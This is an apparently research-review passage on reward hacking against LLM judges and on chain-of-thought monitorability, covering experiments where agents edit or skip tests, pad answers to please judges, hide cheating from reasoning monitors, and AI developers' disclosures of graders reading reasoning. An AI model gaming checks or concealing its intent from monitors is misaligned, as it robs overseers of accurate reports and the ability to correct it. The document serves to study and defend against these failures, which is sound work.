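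Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' own errors instead of planted ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and regularly compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. At each check, they considered only the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as satisfied since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models reject.

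With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited a statement that the response only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. Crediting implied statements could let refund trace B pass if the judge infers from the correct refund that the agent checked eligibility.

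Training with a stronger judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including content, so the policy could raise its score by adding claims.

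### From single responses to agent traces

Like Lyu and colleagues, Wong and colleagues graded single responses, not agent traces. Exposure should still be useful for agents, because training can reinforce a sequence of actions only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. But Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns, whereas agents may already do things that mislead a judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of whole traces, found that the judges often preferred needless tool calls to a direct answer.

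Suppose an agent makes needless calls in 10 per cent of its traces, half of those traces fail, and the judge accepts 30 per cent of those failures. A batch of 256 traces would then contain about four undeserved rewards. That is twice the lowest number per step at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in their main runs, although the threshold may be different for agents.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in research agents that search over several turns. Developers usually reward these agents for correct answers and properly formatted tool calls. An agent can earn both rewards by calling a search tool, ignoring the results and answering from memory. One existing agent gradually used a narrower range of tools during training. Ma and colleagues treat this as a sign of gaming the rewards, but the agent may have learned which tools worked best.

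A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent responds. Ma and colleagues require the agent to state after each search whether the results are helpful and, if so, to cite them by number. Training then degrades the cited evidence and rewards the agent if it lowers its estimate of the probability that the evidence is helpful. For example, a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6.

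This usefully supplements citation checks, because an agent can cite a real document it never used. A separate reward gives +1 for each valid citation, and also +1 when the agent says the results were unhelpful and cites nothing. If that were the only process reward, an agent could earn it by dismissing every result.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) identifies a similar risk when a model judge checks an agent's working procedure. If the judge rewards repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result, the agent can earn reward by rerunning the same test without fixing anything. The paper proposes a program that looks for such empty repetition and scores each step −1 or 0. The agent can't raise its total score by adding steps, because no step earns a positive score. According to the paper, this prevents most of the commonly observed tricks, but it can penalize only patterns that someone has listed.

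Long traces may make judges easier to exploit. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, several judges did worse than chance on traces of more than 32,000 tokens. Judges also tended to overlook a violation at the end of a long series of helpful steps. An agent could exploit this weakness by learning to work properly for most of a task and break a rule at the end, although the benchmark did not train agents against the judges.

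### Defences against gaming

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on agents that improve by rewriting their instructions. No model's weights change, but the system keeps rewrites that raise its score, so it can exploit a judge much as training can. In one case, the system filled its explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

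A judge can also overfit to the examples used to tune it. After tuning on 15 code directories, a judge of code quality matched the reference scores on 80 per cent of them but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54, which implies about 41 per cent of the other 39. People had scored only the original 15, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the rest, so some of the drop may reflect errors in the reference scores.

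Wahi's main defence is to let ordinary programs overrule the judge. They reject changes that break the required output format or direct the agent to use forbidden tools, and they undo changes that lower the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds, these checks intervened 13 times. Six of those times, they reversed changes that the judge had approved but that made results worse.

Wahi also recommends adding test cases that no honest agent can pass. Agents scored 100 per cent on a set of contracts when they could read stored answers, and 68.1 per cent when they could not. The set happened to include a case with an absurd reference answer, so the perfect score revealed the cheating. An agent could still avoid detection by failing that case on purpose.

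Other defences try to make the judge harder to learn. The AgentTune training library can randomly reword the judge's instructions and rank attempts against each other instead of scoring them separately. Rewording may not help much if the weakness lies in the judge model. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, three judges not used in training also lost 30 to 34 per cent of their accuracy on the policy's responses. With ranking, the top attempt in a group gets a positive advantage even if every attempt is bad.

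*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, describes a system that queries its judge several times and accepts a run only if all the verdicts agree. If a judge wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad runs at random, three independent queries reduce that rate to 0.8 per cent, but the rate stays at 20 per cent if the judge makes the same mistakes every time. Voting therefore mainly removes random errors, which a policy can't exploit anyway. Another system in the survey retrains its reward model on the policy's latest traces, which addresses repeated errors more directly but requires a reliable source of new labels.

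A developer can also watch for gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family of models, and looks for a growing gap between their scores. This comparison can miss flaws that the two judges share, as some judges did in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

Comparing responses from different stages of training may reveal gaming that is hard to see in any one response. Wang and colleagues used CHERRL to test an agent that searches the training logs for changes between stages. The agent had access to the responses and total scores, but not to the planted bonus. It found the onset of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs.

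Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger judges gave their highest scores. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. On the separate HealthBench test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

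## Experiments on rewarding the written reasoning

The chain of thought is the riskiest part of a trace to reward. The agent can write anything there, and overseers use it as evidence of what the agent is doing and why, so rewarding reasoning for looking good can make that evidence unreliable.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derived a limit on how much the reasoning can help an overseer. Let X be the task, Z the reasoning and Y whether the agent cheated. Compare the best possible monitor that reads the task and the reasoning with the best one that reads only the task. The gain in accuracy satisfies

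0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about cheating once the task is known. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If training lowers I to 0.0002, the gain is at most 2 points, however good the monitor is. A high value doesn't guarantee a gain in practice, because a real monitor may fail to interpret the reasoning or may misjudge what counts as cheating.

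### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured this gain while training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model worked as an agent on small code repositories and received reward when all the tests passed. It learned two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment, which were to end the program before all the tests had run and to cause the tests to be skipped.

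A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers used its results to score two monitors. Both monitors were GPT-4o with the same instructions, but only one could read the reasoning.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

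GPT-4o was worse at programming than the agent, but it could catch the hacks because the agent often stated its plan in its reasoning. The precision figures are rough because the monitors were checking for any misbehaviour, while the text search detected only these two hacks. Both hacks were visible in the code, so a stronger judge might need the reasoning less.

### Penalizing suspect reasoning

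Baker and colleagues then tested the effect of making the monitor's verdict part of the reward. They trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks, instructing it not to edit the tests but leaving it able to do so. A run counted as cheating if the final code passed all the tests with the agent's edits but failed at least one of the original tests. The monitor read only the agent's reasoning.

Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more and was open about it. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost all the cheating. In a second run, the agent earned reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor.

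With the penalty, the agent produced more genuine solutions throughout training and cheated less than the unpenalized agent. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the reasoning read like ordinary debugging, and then the agent changed a test so that it would pass.

Under GRPO, such a reward can teach an agent to conceal cheating. In a group with one genuine solution, one run that cheats openly and one that cheats without mentioning it, the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so the advantages are +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. Training therefore reinforces silent cheating as strongly as honest work. If the agent can't solve the problem, a group with one open and one silent cheat gives advantages of −1 and +1, so training only teaches the agent to cheat without mentioning it.

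The researchers also used the monitor to filter trained agents' solutions, letting each agent try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the penalized agent solved more tasks genuinely than the unpenalized agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalized agent's accepted solutions, while it stayed low among the unpenalized agent's. But midway through training, the unpenalized agent often failed to produce any solution that the monitor would accept.

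A developer would ideally stop training just before concealment begins. Baker and colleagues could identify that point because they had a separate test for cheating. Without one, a developer would see the monitor stop flagging cheating and might conclude that the agent had become honest.

This was a simple form of cheating, and a monitor that also read the actions would have seen the edited test. More complex hacks may be harder to carry out without a written plan. Baker and colleagues expect this reliance on written plans to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

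They therefore suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model or more expensive inference, in return for reasoning that overseers can still use. The tax arises because training on the reasoning can improve results, shorten the reasoning and make it fit to show to users. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests having a separate model summarize or clean up the reasoning for users instead. It advises developers not to apply strong optimization pressure to the reasoning itself, and to use even light pressure with extreme caution.

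### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding only the output isn't safe either, because a penalty on the output can also change the reasoning. The paper calls this feedback spillover and gives two causes. First, the same weights produce both kinds of text, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may avoid it in its reasoning too. Second, the output depends on the reasoning that came before it. If reasoning that omits the subject tends to lead to an output that omits it, training reinforces that reasoning.

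They tested a remedy for each cause. Using separate models for the reasoning and the output addresses the shared weights. The other remedy, reward targeting, keeps the output penalty from affecting the reasoning. In simplified form, with g for the change in the weights that makes a piece of text more likely, the updates are

ordinary update = (task reward + penalty) · (g for reasoning + g for output)

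targeted update = task reward · (g for reasoning) + (task reward + penalty) · (g for output)

For example, suppose the refund agent makes two attempts, skipping the eligibility check but giving a correct refund each time. It earns 1 for each correct refund and loses 1 if it admits in its message that it skipped the check. In the first attempt, it mentions the skipped check in both its reasoning and its message, so it scores 0. In the second, it mentions it in neither, so it scores 1. The ordinary update favours the reasoning that leaves out the skipped check, while the targeted update gives the reasoning in both attempts the same credit.

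Drori and colleagues tested the remedies on three tasks, with ten runs for each condition.

| Task and model | What the output penalty targeted | Effect on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer stored in the checking program (Qwen3-8B) | Mentioning the program or reading its code | Fewer mentions, though the agent still submitted the stored answer | No spillover, high reward |
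| Factor the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Mostly restored, same reward |
| Answer a question with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the agent still used the hint | Mentions restored, reward near zero |

In the polynomial task, the penalized behaviour was writing the expanded derivative, and the model stopped writing it. A reader pointed this out, and one of the researchers agreed. The result is therefore not a case of concealment, unlike the results of the other two tasks, where the model continued to do what it no longer mentioned. In the hint task, even one remedy alone reduced the reward.

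In an earlier note by the same group, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a judge penalized the agent for talking about reading the checking program. The agent's pass rate was 82.6 per cent with the penalty and 93.8 per cent without it. A commenter suggested that rewards that encourage concealment might therefore be uncompetitive. One of the researchers replied that a single run four times as long had reached 87 per cent, and that its reasoning mentioned the program even less. Using separate models made training runs about 30 per cent longer.

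That judge read the agent's explanations with the commands removed, so it could penalize the agent for admitting that it had read the program but not for reading it. An event-grounded judge could penalize the command itself, so the agent would gain nothing by leaving the admission out. The researchers had made the task impossible to solve honestly, so the agent had no acceptable way to earn the task reward. Commenters expected less spillover in larger models that distinguish more clearly between reasoning and answers, but these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

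### Predicting which rewards do harm

Not every reward on reasoning makes it less useful to an overseer. In 2026, researchers proposed a way to predict the effect before training. They divide the total reward into one part that depends only on the text of the reasoning and one that depends only on the output. The output reward determines what the model has to work out, and the reasoning reward determines which words it can use while doing so. The two rewards can be related in three ways:

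- They conflict if text that scores well cannot describe what the model must do to earn the output reward.
- They are orthogonal if some text can both score well and describe it accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can state a plan to cheat in capitals.
- They are aligned if writing text that scores well also leads the model to do work that improves the output.

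The researchers expected monitorability to fall only when the rewards conflict. They tested this on two tasks: inserting a backdoor into code and tracking a series of coin flips. As predicted, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and remained high under the others. Even a length penalty can conflict with the output reward. In the coin task, the penalty led the model to use abbreviations so ambiguous that a reader could no longer tell what the model was tracking.

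Language models were also much harder to train on conflicting rewards, because they have a strong tendency to write out their reasoning openly. This may explain why some experiments with such rewards found no concealment. In mathematics, the rewards are aligned because writing a correct step usually helps the model reach the right answer, which helps explain why process supervision worked reasonably well there.

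The refund agent shows how the classification applies to trace judges.

| Reward on the reasoning | Reward on the result | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for mentioning a skipped check | Correct refund, with or without a check | Conflict when the agent skips the check |
| Credit for numbering the steps | Correct refund, with or without a check | Orthogonal |
| Credit for working out the return deadline correctly | Correct refund | Aligned |
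| Credit for stating that the check was made | Correct refund and a real check in the log | No conflict, because the statement is true |

The false claim in trace C would earn the same credit without the log requirement in the last row. Grounding the rest of the reward in events can therefore remove a conflict. But the conflict returns if the agent finds a way to stage the check, for example by entering a false purchase date, and would lose reward for mentioning the trick in its reasoning.

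A developer using the classification has to know what the agent will do to earn the output reward, including any loopholes it will exploit. That was known in these experiments but often isn't in practice. The framework also assumes that the reasoning is informative at the start and that the model needs it to do the task.

### Losing the evidence without a reward on reasoning

When the model doesn't need written reasoning to exploit a reward, the reasoning can become misleading even if nobody scores it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the task. The reward depended only on the output, with no penalty for admitting anything. A monitor given the task and the reasoning had to decide whether the model was pursuing a different goal.

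The monitorability score in the table combines the share of reward-induced hacks that the monitor flags with the share of other responses that it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Instruction | What the reward favoured | Responses that hacked | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
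| Score two equally good responses fairly | The response from Google's Gemini | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write code that passes all tests | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. In the first task, the reasoning was often about how to stay within the limit, but the answer that followed could be three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing an older monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average score by only 0.09, because the reasoning often no longer contained the information the monitor needed.

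Yan and Hewitt chose rewards that directly opposed the instructions, which would be an unusual mistake in real training. However, when they removed the word limit from the prompt so that nothing contradicted the reward, the score changed little, from 0.21 to 0.19.

In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, training on the task reward alone sharply reduced monitor accuracy in two of three environments. In one, the model solved hard mathematics problems, but the reward also accepted any negative answer. In the other, the model translated theorems into formal statements and was rewarded for any that compiled, even meaningless ones. Adding a reward for avoiding the monitor's suspicion made accuracy worse in all three environments. In the third, a coding task, the agent cheated less for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps, then learned to evade the monitor and went back to cheating. Baker and colleagues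 saw a similar pattern with a different model.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasoning for predicting the output, whether or not it looked good. For an output o written after reasoning z, the reward, before scaling for length, is

log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z′) over all the reasoning z′ in the group)

Suppose a group has four attempts. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If its probability is 0.8 after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward is zero, because the output does not depend on which one came before it. When an attempt cheats, reasoning that describes an honest solution gets a low reward if it makes the cheating output unlikely.

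This reward kept monitor accuracy high in the mathematics and coding environments, even while the agent was also rewarded for satisfying the monitor. Cheating never became common in mathematics, and the agent unlearned it in coding. In the theorem environment, cheating fell but was still common enough to be a problem.

An agent might game this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers told a larger model that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. This raised the share of reasoning with at least two copies of the answer from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent, but a judge identified only 0.9 per cent of responses as deliberate gaming. The researchers found no meaningful effect on the average reward.

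In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to repair a coding model that had already learned to evade a monitor. They gave no reward for correct code and limited how far the output could change for any given reasoning. The share of responses that cheated fell from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85 to 17 per cent of all responses, though the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained.

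Yan and Hewitt's remedy teaches the model to state what its reward favours. A language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and writes several descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then train a new model with that description in half of its prompts, but update the model as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to mention the reward unprompted.

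The monitor then caught 85 per cent of the hacks, up from 18 per cent. The models still hacked in 79 per cent of responses, down from 87 per cent, so the method exposes hacking more than it prevents it. The method also caused false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, especially in the task of scoring two responses.

These methods reward something other than a judge's approval of the reasoning, which may be why they avoid the failure that Baker and colleagues saw. They all come from controlled experiments with known loopholes, and none has yet been shown to work on a frontier agent with long traces.

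### What a trace judge should read

One option is to hide the reasoning from the judge but let it read the agent's messages, actions and observations. A false claim in the reasoning then can't earn reward directly, and the rewritten reasoning that changed verdicts in *Gaming the Judge* would have no effect. However, hiding the reasoning also weakens detection. In Baker and colleagues' test, the monitor that couldn't read the reasoning missed 40 per cent of the hacks, while the one that could missed 5 per cent.

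A penalty on the agent's messages can change its written reasoning even when that reasoning is hidden from the judge, because GRPO applies the judge's verdict to every word the agent wrote. Developers also need to check that the reasoning is really hidden, because graders have read it by accident during the training of some released models.

A stricter option is to judge only actions and observations. The agent's reward then doesn't depend on how persuasive or candid its message is. This is enough to separate the refund traces, but the judge can't penalize an agent that handles the refund properly and then tells the customer something false. A separate check could compare specific claims in the message with the log. If it penalizes only contradictions, an agent that truthfully admits to skipping a step is penalized no more than one that doesn't mention it. Actions can also contain text that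 the agent wrote, such as notes and code comments, so judging only actions and observations reduces the influence of the agent's own account but doesn't remove it.

The third option is to audit the reasoning but not use it for reward. A separate monitor reads the reasoning and reports to people, who investigate and fix the environment, as OpenAI's researchers did with the two widespread hacks. The audit takes computation and staff time, and the agent keeps earning reward for cheating until someone fixes the environment.

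Developers also must not use the audit to choose which traces the agent trains on. If 950 of 1,000 cheating runs state the plan and the developer discards every run the monitor flags, the remaining 50 are those that cheat without stating it. Training on them would teach the agent concealment, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues note that fixing only the loopholes the monitor finds could have a similar but weaker effect, although they have seen no evidence of it.

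An auditor also needs to know whether the reasoning is still informative. Anwar and colleagues estimate mutual information without labels, so a developer could track it during training. When they rewarded the agent for satisfying the monitor, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together in coding and mathematics, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. In the theorem environment the correlation was −0.1, so the estimate would have given no useful warning there.

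## What developers found when graders had read the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they accidentally let graders read the chain of thought while training models they later released. A grader here is a judge or program whose score feeds into the reward. These cases involve larger models and probably far more training than the experiments on penalizing reasoning. But nobody designed them as experiments, so it is hard to tell what effect the exposure had.

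### OpenAI's disclosure

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, during part of their training. It found the problem by scanning earlier training runs with an automatic detection system it had built. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, read a draft of the disclosure and reported in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories.

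OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared a grader that could read the reasoning with one that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts, neither of which could read it. OpenAI also found that its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour and other properties from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

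In separate experiments, OpenAI rewarded models for particular features of their reasoning, such as sounding more confident, and did not see substantial changes. All but one of these experiments applied such rewards to more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

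### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic had disclosed a larger error a month earlier. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a technical error let reward code see the reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. This code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to score responses. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

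Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had already reported a different, much smaller error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier case, in Claude Opus 4, and attributes it to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training on the reasoning. Readers' comments on that piece give the figures for two later models.

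| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Affected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Requests for long reports on misuse, mostly late in training |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, larger error | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Computer use, office work, some science and mathematics |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far fewer than Opus 4.7 | – |

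Anthropic's stated policy was not a reliable guide to what happened in training. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 card that the training of some earlier models could in principle have penalized unwanted content in their reasoning.

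Anthropic does not know whether the 8 per cent error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

One of its tests did show a large change between earlier models. In SHADE-Arena, an agent must complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for Opus 4.6. The two models evaded the monitor about equally often when they could plan in a scratchpad hidden from it. The change therefore seems to be in what Opus 4.6 writes when the monitor can read its reasoning, rather than in its general skill at sabotage.

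Anthropic suggested two possible causes. Opus 4.6 had learned partly from the reasoning of earlier models, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its replies to users, where ordinary rewards apply. The card mentioned only the smaller error, because Anthropic did not disclose the larger one until April.

Anthropic also tested whether the wording of the reasoning hid information. It trained one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on the reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another copy on paraphrases of that reasoning. The two copies performed about equally well, so the original wording probably contained little useful information that paraphrasing would destroy. But this test cannot detect whether the reasoning left something out.

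### Whether the graders used what they saw

A grader's access to the reasoning can affect training only if the reasoning changes the reward. One reader of Redwood's article argued that access would make no difference in Anthropic's case, because the reward for office work or computer use should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a reward model instructed to judge only task completion might still give a lower score if the model wrote that it intended to cheat.

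Whether training rewards an agent for leaving things out of its reasoning depends on the type of grader. In refund trace B, the agent pays without checking eligibility. A program that looks only for the payment would ignore a sentence in the reasoning such as "I'll skip the eligibility check." A model that reads the whole transcript might deduct points for that sentence, and the agent could then earn more by omitting it. According to Anthropic's report, preference models were given the reasoning in some cases, so this concern applies to at least part of the 8 per cent.

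### How a weak effect could still matter

OpenAI's comparison of graders could miss a small effect from seeing the reasoning. Redwood Research points out that two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3 per cent of trajectories because their prompts differ. In that case, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent of verdicts.

In a very large training run, 1 per cent might be enough. Redwood guesses that the whole run for GPT-5.4 Thinking could have used ten trillion tokens. The number of tokens in trajectories whose verdicts changed could then be as high as

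10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁹

Redwood thinks even this fraction may exceed the amount of training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI did not disclose the scale of its training because the information is commercially sensitive.

Redwood's estimate assumes that a weak effect on the reward changes the policy in proportion to its size, but under GRPO the change can be larger. Suppose 16 attempts would all have scored 1, but the grader gives one of them 0.9 because of a sentence in its reasoning. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had scored 0. If eight of the 16 attempts had failed anyway, the same deduction would only lower a successful attempt's advantage from 1.00 to 0.82. A small bias in the grader therefore matters most on tasks where the attempts would otherwise get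 the same score.

OpenAI's experiments with deliberate pressure on the reasoning partly answer this concern. Redwood found them compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, but noted that training may change other properties at different speeds. It suggested repeating the experiments with a property closer to the worry, such as how often a model mentions a goal its developers did not intend.

### Statements too rare to move the score

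In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code for OpenAI's monitorability score, g-mean², and most of the test data. The score multiplies the share of relevant cases that a monitor detects by the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that detects 80 per cent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other cases scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If a model stops making a rare kind of statement and the monitor therefore misses one more of every 1,000 relevant cases, the score falls by less than 0.001.

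Redwood describes how this could hide a serious change. Suppose a power-seeking goal appeared in GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. Training might then teach the model to leave the goal out of its reasoning, while the rest of the reasoning and the monitorability score stayed the same.

The review overstates the amount of training involved in this example. It puts the share of all trajectories at 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent is 1.5 in 100,000. The scenario is therefore weaker than Redwood's figure suggests, though still possible.

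Redwood thinks it unlikely that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things, and puts the chance at about 3 per cent. OpenAI staff also called this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to know that the model made no such statements, but the public evidence does not establish this. They added information to the disclosure in response to earlier questions from Redwood.

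Even if the scenario were true, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had goals they did not want. Models trained on the model's outputs could also inherit the problem.

### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

Redwood Research proposed that developers check for exposed reasoning by sampling random trajectories, changing only the reasoning, and seeing whether the reward changes. *Gaming the Judge* used the same kind of edit to fool judges. If a grader's scores for the same text vary, the developer can score each version several times and look for a difference larger than that variation.

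The result depends on what the developer writes in place of the original reasoning. Replacing one ordinary piece of debugging with another may not change the reward, even if the grader can read both. A better test would insert concerning statements, such as a plan to cheat or a power-seeking goal, into otherwise normal trajectories. This would show how such statements affect the reward, and the developer would not have to wait for the model to write one. It would not detect spillover, in which rewarding only the output also changes the reasoning.

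A simpler check is to read exactly what the grader receives. Redwood suggests that auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. If 8 per cent of samples contain exposed reasoning, there is a 99.98 per cent chance that a random 100 will include at least one of them. At OpenAI's 1.5 per cent the chance is 78 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is 1 per cent. Finding an error that rare with 95 per cent probability would take about 30,000 samples, so the check has to be automatic.

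Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work. It also estimates that one person might have needed a couple of weeks to build a process that would catch most such errors before training. It presents these figures as speculation about a company whose internal systems it has not seen.

Outsiders are unlikely to find such errors from a model's behaviour. In the same article, written before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, citing how openly the models described their intent to misbehave.

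### What a control run would add

A control run would train the same model on the same tasks but hide the reasoning from the grader. Without one, a stable monitorability score is not enough to establish that letting the grader see the reasoning had no effect. The score might have risen with the reasoning hidden, or another part of training might have offset a drop caused by showing it.

A change in the score is just as hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 mentioned its side task much less often than Opus 4.5, but their training also differed in ways other than exposed reasoning. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 has the same weakness. According to the comments on Redwood's article, exposure fell sharply between those two models, with no significant effect on SHADE-Arena or on tests of monitorability. This is mild evidence that the exposure did little harm. But Opus 4.8 may have inherited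 habits from earlier models, and then the drop in exposure would not have reversed any damage.

OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to a control, and such a run could also help show whether exposure changes how often a model makes rare statements. Suppose a model trained without exposure makes a certain statement once in 1,000 traces. A sample of 3,000 traces would have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. If the exposed model made the statement half as often, a developer would need about 30,000 traces from each model to distinguish them with reasonable confidence. Training produces far more traces than that, but the developer would have to know what kind of statement to look for.

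A control run also removes only the exposure that would have happened during that run. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If the exposed model and its control both start from such transcripts, comparing them will not reveal effects they both inherited.

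### Developers' current practice

After its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced on X that it was improving real-time detection of graded reasoning, safeguards against accidental grading, and stress tests of monitorability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

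Anthropic's policy is not to train against any monitor that reads a model's reasoning or internal activations, but it reports two exceptions for Mythos Preview. One is the 8 per cent error, and the other is that filters with access to the reasoning helped select some of the earlier models' transcripts for supervised training. Depending on what they remove, such filters could teach concealment, just as discarding every run that a monitor flags would.

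Anthropic took more care when it added training tasks to stop Mythos Preview from exceeding its permissions or taking destructive shortcuts. These tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding the misconduct, not for completing the work, so it had no task reward to gain by misbehaving covertly.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not keep it informative, however. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. It described this as reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it.

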